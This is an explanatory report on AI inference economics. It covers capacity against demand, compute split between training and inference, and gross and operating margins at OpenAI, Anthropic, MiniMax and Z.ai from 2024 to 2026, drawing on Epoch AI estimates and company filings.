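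Long inputs greatly reduce how many tokens the chips can write. Epoch estimated that they could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, but only 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens and 500 million with 128,000, a plausible length for a long coding session. Sixteen times as much input therefore cuts output by a factor of 40, so a lab that charges a constant rate per token could earn less on its longest requests. However, Epoch treated each request as a single exchange, and providers can save some of this work by storing text that the model has already processed.

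Computing power was growing 3.4x a year and memory speed 4.1x. Because the slower of the two eventually limits capacity, Epoch concluded that capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4x a year. It estimated, from much weaker evidence, that demand was growing roughly 10x a year.

That evidence included the roughly 1.2 billion tokens a second that Google processes and an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of around 5 billion a second for all providers. Epoch described both as growing around 10x a year. But according to figures that DatologyAI collected, Google went from 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025 to 3.2 quadrillion in 2026, a 6.7x increase. The previous year's rise, from 9.7 trillion, was almost 50-fold. At the 6.7x rate, Google's demand is still growing faster than Epoch's estimate of capacity, but by a factor of two rather than three.

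These totals also count only the tokens that providers delivered. If deliveries grew 10x while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4x, the remaining factor of three must have come from idle chips, smaller models or more efficient software. Epoch thought that more efficient models had arguably made the growth possible. The totals are therefore evidence that use grew very fast, but not that providers were turning customers away.

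Epoch separately estimated demand by extrapolating from the heaviest users. Reports said that some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day on tokens and that Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software engineer in the world who uses AI daily used it as intensively, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. That is well below the 20 billion the chips could supply for short requests, but mostly above the 500 million for the longest ones. Apple's figure was a spending limit rather than actual use, and engineers at the largest technology companies are unlikely to be typical.

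### Heavier use in autumn 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their raw computing speed. Combining this index with chip sales gives an estimate of 4.6x annual growth in agentic inference capacity, above the 3.4x that Epoch estimated in May. But if demand for agentic tasks is growing 10x a year, capacity is still falling behind.

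Some of the fastest growth in inference use is inside the labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

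Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, described OpenAI's chart as showing median daily spending of almost nothing in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June. After a pause, it climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's data that spending had recently been doubling roughly every month. That rate can't last long, because ten more doublings would take the median to over $600,000 a day.

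OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their tokens, which probably cost the company less than the list price. Their use counts as R&D compute, so it doesn't reduce the gross margin on customers, but it shows how much a skilled user can consume when nobody sets a limit. A subscriber to the $200-a-month plan who used agents as much as the median researcher would use $200 worth of tokens, at list prices, in a third of a day. If serving GPT models costs OpenAI half of what it charges, as Epoch AI guessed in May, that subscriber would cost the company about $300 a day.

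Most subscribers are far below that level. According to Epoch AI's ChatGPT usage explorer, the median active user sent 14 messages a month in 2023 and 36 in 2025, growth of about 1.6x a year. The top 10% of users sent 63% of all prompts, about 15 times as many per person as everyone else. Because use is so concentrated, a lab can protect much of its subscription margin with limits that most customers would never notice.

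### How scarcity can protect margins

If demand outgrows capacity, providers can raise prices. Epoch expected tokens from large models to become more expensive and ordinary users to shift to smaller, cheaper models. For example, a lab that charges $10 per million tokens and spends $5 to produce them would have a margin of 50%. If a shortage let it charge $15 while its costs stayed the same, its margin would rise to 67%.

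A shortage also gives labs a reason to limit how much subscribers can use. Anthropic has reduced its quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Lower quotas free up chips for customers who pay by the token, although some subscribers may leave for a rival with looser limits.

Labs may not keep the benefit, because many rent their computing power. If the owners of the chips also raised their prices by half, the lab in the example would spend $7.50 to earn $15, and its margin would return to 50%. A lab with a long contract at a fixed rent would do better than one that has to renew during the shortage. It is also unclear whether prices have risen. Phillips reported a fall in token price indexes, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage, although an average across many models could fall even while the largest ones became more expensive to use.

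## How do labs divide their compute, and does inference leave them a profit?

Labs use similar chips to develop models and to serve customers, so compute used for one isn't available for the other. Inference revenue must cover the cost of inference and, eventually, the cost of R&D. In 2024, Epoch argued that a lab should use about as much compute for training as for inference.

### The case for an even split

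Epoch AI based its comparison of training and inference compute on Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Large models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. Training one model therefore took a similar amount of compute to running OpenAI's models for a year. Epoch's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gave a reason why this was probably not a coincidence.

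Within limits, a lab can use more compute for training and less for inference, or the reverse, and get answers of the same quality. It can train a small model on extra text, which reduces the compute needed for each answer, or it can train less and have the model attempt each question several times. As a rule of thumb, a lab that uses ten times as much compute for one can use a tenth as much for the other. For example, a lab that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could switch to 10 units for each, which would cut its total from 101 units to 20.

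The exchange rate doesn't have to be one for one. Say that b orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more training save a orders of magnitude of inference, and that a lab spends T on training and I on inference. If it shifts towards training by an amount t, its total becomes

10^(bt) × T + 10^(−at) × I.

At the cheapest split, a tiny shift in either direction saves nothing, so the derivative at t = 0 is zero. That gives bT = aI, and training's share of the total is

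T / (T + I) = a / (a + b).

If using 10 times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference by a factor of 100, for example, training should take two-thirds of the compute. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs 100 times as much compute to cut inference compute by a factor of 10. By the same rule, a lab should then use twice as much compute for inference as for reinforcement learning.

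A lab would spend ten times as much compute on training as on inference, or the reverse, only if a and b differed tenfold, and Epoch AI found no evidence of such an uneven trade-off. The argument fails if a lab can no longer trade one for the other, because a lab that has already done everything it can to make inference cheaper may still spend most of its compute on it. Labs also have to decide how much to train before they know how many customers they will have.

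### OpenAI's compute in 2024

The best early evidence comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. They listed that year's spending as $1.8 billion for inference, $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research compute cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and added the training cost to get about $5 billion of R&D compute. If the period was four years, the total would be $7 billion.

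Only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million and the three high ones $1.2 billion, so the estimate is rough, but even the high figure is less than the spending on inference.

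OpenAI therefore spent about a third as much on inference as on R&D, but more than three times as much as on final training runs. Both gaps are smaller than tenfold, so both are consistent with the parity argument, though a prediction that allows such large gaps is easy to meet. Whether inference had overtaken training depends on what counts as training. The tradeoff Epoch described mostly concerns the final run, but experiments also make models better and cheaper to run.

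The split also depends on timing, because a lab develops models this year for customers it will serve next year. A fast-growing lab can therefore spend more on R&D than on inference in a given year, even if it spends no more on developing each model than on running it. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 was nearly three times its inference bill for that year, but well below its 2025 inference bill of about $8.8 billion.

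The investor figures included a projection for the last quarter of 2024. They also left out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch thought this compute was significant but probably smaller than OpenAI's own inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI received only 20% of the revenue from it, and has received none since April 2026.

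R&D compute also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem before the lab updates the model, and labs also use models to generate training data. In company accounts, though, "inference" usually means only the compute used to serve customers.

### Other labs and later years

Epoch AI has estimated the same division at Anthropic and at two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The 2025 figures for OpenAI come from the GPT-5 study by Sevilla and colleagues.

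| Lab and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.3 billion | $8.8 billion | 49% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's spending moved from mostly R&D to an almost even split within a year, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also notes. Z.ai spent 20 times as much on R&D as on inference, well outside the range consistent with the parity argument, but it had very few customers to serve.

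Labs are more consistent in spending only a small share of their R&D compute on final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. For the Chinese labs, they estimated how many calculations each released model needed, then converted that into chip-hours and dollars. A single video model, Hailuo 02, made up about 40% of MiniMax's total for final training runs, and its estimated cost ranged from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

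These percentages are shares of spending. Final training runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a long training run does.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion in a year, even though its new flagship model took less compute to train than the last one. Reasoning training made it possible to match a given performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, so OpenAI could use a smaller model. Smaller models cost less per token to run, which offsets some of the cost of their longer answers.

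### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Sevilla and colleagues tried to find out whether a single generation of models made money. Because OpenAI's accounts don't report each model separately, they looked at everything the company sold between the releases of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Revenue was about $1 billion in July and $1.7 billion in December, which suggested a total of roughly $6 billion for the period.

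They put inference at about $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit of $2 billion and a gross margin of about 30%. Staff cost another $1 billion or so, marketing $0.5 billion, and offices, lawyers and administration $0.2 billion. Their median operating margin, before R&D, was −5%, with a 90% interval from −30% to 10%. According to press reports, OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which would have turned a near break-even into a clear loss.

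The gross profit didn't cover development either. In the four months before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D, including salaries and data. Compute made up about 60% of its R&D spending that year, so R&D compute alone was roughly $3 billion, still more than the $2 billion of gross profit. The choice of four months is somewhat arbitrary, since GPT-5 benefited from earlier work on o1 and o3, and some of the spending will benefit later models. With GPT-5.2 included, gross profit through early March 2026 was about $4 billion, against more than $7 billion of R&D spending.

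The study can't show whether reasoning made GPT-5 less profitable than earlier models, because Sevilla and colleagues didn't have OpenAI's inference bill for those four months. They took an estimate for all of 2025 and assigned GPT-5 a share in proportion to its revenue. The 30% margin is therefore essentially OpenAI's margin for the whole year, with a small allowance for other computing equipment.

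### Why OpenAI's 2025 margin could be 33%, 43% or 70%

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference in 2025 by working backwards from its revenue of $13.1 billion and a press report of a 33% margin, so their estimate can't be used to confirm that margin. A separate report put inference spending at "over $8bn", which would make the margin at most 39%.

About $4.5 billion of the inference bill was spent serving paying users. Subtracting only that from revenue leaves a margin of 66%, close to the compute margin of about 70% that The Information reported for October. The 66% is slightly lower because it is an average for a year in which the compute margin was rising. Most of the difference between 33% and 70% therefore comes from the cost of serving free users.

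OpenAI's audited accounts provide a third figure. Zitron published numbers from them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified those numbers. OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of what it sells, was $7.5 billion, which implies a gross margin of 43%. That cost was smaller than Epoch's estimate for inference alone, probably because OpenAI counted some of the compute for free users as a marketing expense.

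The choice of measure even changes the direction of the trend:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue less all inference (Sevilla and colleagues) | 40% | 33% |
| Revenue less inference for paying users | 52% at year's end | 66% for the year, about 70% in October |
| Revenue less audited cost of revenue | 28% | 43% |

The 40% margin in the top row comes from reports that OpenAI had $4 billion in revenue in 2024 and spent $2.4 billion on inference and hosting. Audited revenue was $3.7 billion, and inference spending was $1.8 billion according to the investor documents. Differences of that size are enough to create or erase a seven-point fall, so the decline from 40% to 33% is weak evidence that margins shrank.

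Subtracting every cost except R&D avoids the question of where OpenAI books the compute for free users. On the audited figures, this margin improved from −26% in 2024 to −13% in 2025. The 2025 figure is lower than Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 but inside its interval. The improvement came almost entirely from administrative costs, which fell from 25% of revenue to 12%. Cost of revenue and marketing together took up 102% of revenue in 2024 and 101% in 2025. OpenAI's gross margin rose, but costs booked as marketing grew by nearly as much as a share of revenue.

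It is unclear from OpenAI's accounts how much of its marketing expense was compute for free users. Marketing cost $5.7 billion in 2025, but only $527 million of that went to Microsoft, which received $17.2 billion from OpenAI that year. Either OpenAI rented most of its compute for free users elsewhere, or it recorded much of the cost under another heading. OpenAI also paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for R&D, which is more than Epoch's estimate of its R&D compute from all suppliers. If that payment was all for compute, R&D made up about 55% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 rather than 49%.

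### An outside forecast, graded two years later

In *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2024), the research firm FutureSearch had reached a much more favourable estimate for one part of OpenAI's business, the API, which developers pay for by the token. It calculated how long an Nvidia A100 chip needed to write a million tokens (28 hours for the original GPT-4, about five for GPT-4o) and assumed that OpenAI used only 38% of the capacity it rented, because it needed spare capacity for busy hours and future growth. FutureSearch estimated that in June 2024 OpenAI spent about $10 million on compute to earn $41 million from the API, a margin of 75%.

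Most of that cost came from idle chips. If the chips had been fully used, the same work would have cost about $4 million, for a margin of around 90%. A lab can therefore improve its margin without any technical advance by keeping its chips busier.

In August 2024, less than three months after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI halved the model's price for input tokens and cut its price for output tokens by a third. FutureSearch thought competition had forced the cut, since costs were unlikely to have fallen so fast. It estimated that the margin would drop to 55% if the cost per token stayed the same.

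FutureSearch assessed its earlier work in August 2026. It had been badly wrong about API revenue, which it expected to keep shrinking but which grew from about $500 million a year to $3.3 billion in twelve months. Nobody can check the 75% and 55% margins, because OpenAI has never published its API margin. The closest figures are for its compute margin on all paying customers, not just API users. That margin rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 52% in December 2024 and about 70% in October 2025.

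FutureSearch had also predicted that margins would stay above 50% through 2025. It judged that this held for OpenAI's products as a whole but not for its newest models, citing Epoch's figure of 30% for the GPT-5 period. That comparison is mistaken, because Epoch's figure covers all of OpenAI's products, including older models such as GPT-4o. The figure is lower mainly because it includes free users.

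According to the review, the excessive optimism came from leaving out the number of tokens per answer. This omission is a good reason not to apply the 2024 estimate to ChatGPT, but it doesn't make the API margin wrong, because API customers pay for the extra tokens.

### Anthropic's filings in 2026

Anthropic's move to the stock market produced much firmer figures. Its bill for compute and infrastructure covers R&D as well as inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year, and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, gives the third-quarter bill and the ratio of revenue to compute in the second and third quarters. Together they imply these figures for each quarter:

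| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | All compute and infrastructure | Revenue left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 28% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 52% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 42% |

In the first nine months of 2025, by contrast, Anthropic spent $1.72 on compute for every dollar it earned.

These figures set a lower limit on the gross margin, though Sacra warns that they don't establish the margin itself. Inference is only part of the bill, so if the bill includes all the compute that serves customers, the share of revenue left after inference alone must have been above 52% in the second quarter and above 42% in the third. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That looks too low, unless it also subtracts other costs, such as payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude.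 Anthropic had projected a margin of 40% for 2025, so its margin very probably rose in the first half of 2026.

Most of Anthropic's revenue also grows with use. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, and 21% came from subscriptions.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which counts R&D as a cost but excludes stock-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company mainly blamed compute rented on short contracts, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. Sacra puts this short-term compute at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's bill. The higher price seems to reflect a shortage of chips, with much of the benefit going to the chips' owners.

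Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. If Anthropic had collected that money, compute spending would have been 56% of revenue instead of 58%. That share was 48% in the second quarter, so lower prices account for about two points of the ten-point increase. The rest came from more expensive compute and from compute growing faster than sales, but the total doesn't show how much of that growth was for customers and how much was for R&D.

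In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic's had reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Much of its future spending is already fixed by contracts, under which it owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from September, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that Anthropic's annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its longer-term commitments. If sales grow too slowly to reach that level, margins will suffer however efficient inference becomes.

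### OpenAI's losses in 2026

OpenAI still spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, an adjusted operating margin of −109%, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The margin improved from −150% in the second quarter because revenue rose by almost half, helped by new models, more use of agents and aggressive price cuts. OpenAI's loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

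The gap between OpenAI's −109% and Anthropic's 15% is partly due to different accounting. Anthropic counts everything customers spend on its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. But no plausible adjustment to revenue would close the gap.

R&D probably explains most of OpenAI's loss. In 2025, OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on R&D, more than its revenue, and its loss before R&D was under $2 billion. For 2026, it committed to about $50 billion of compute, according to Epoch AI. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, which alone exceeds its third-quarter revenue. The reported results for 2026 don't divide compute between R&D and inference, so the −109% figure could be consistent with either a healthy or a poor margin on serving customers.
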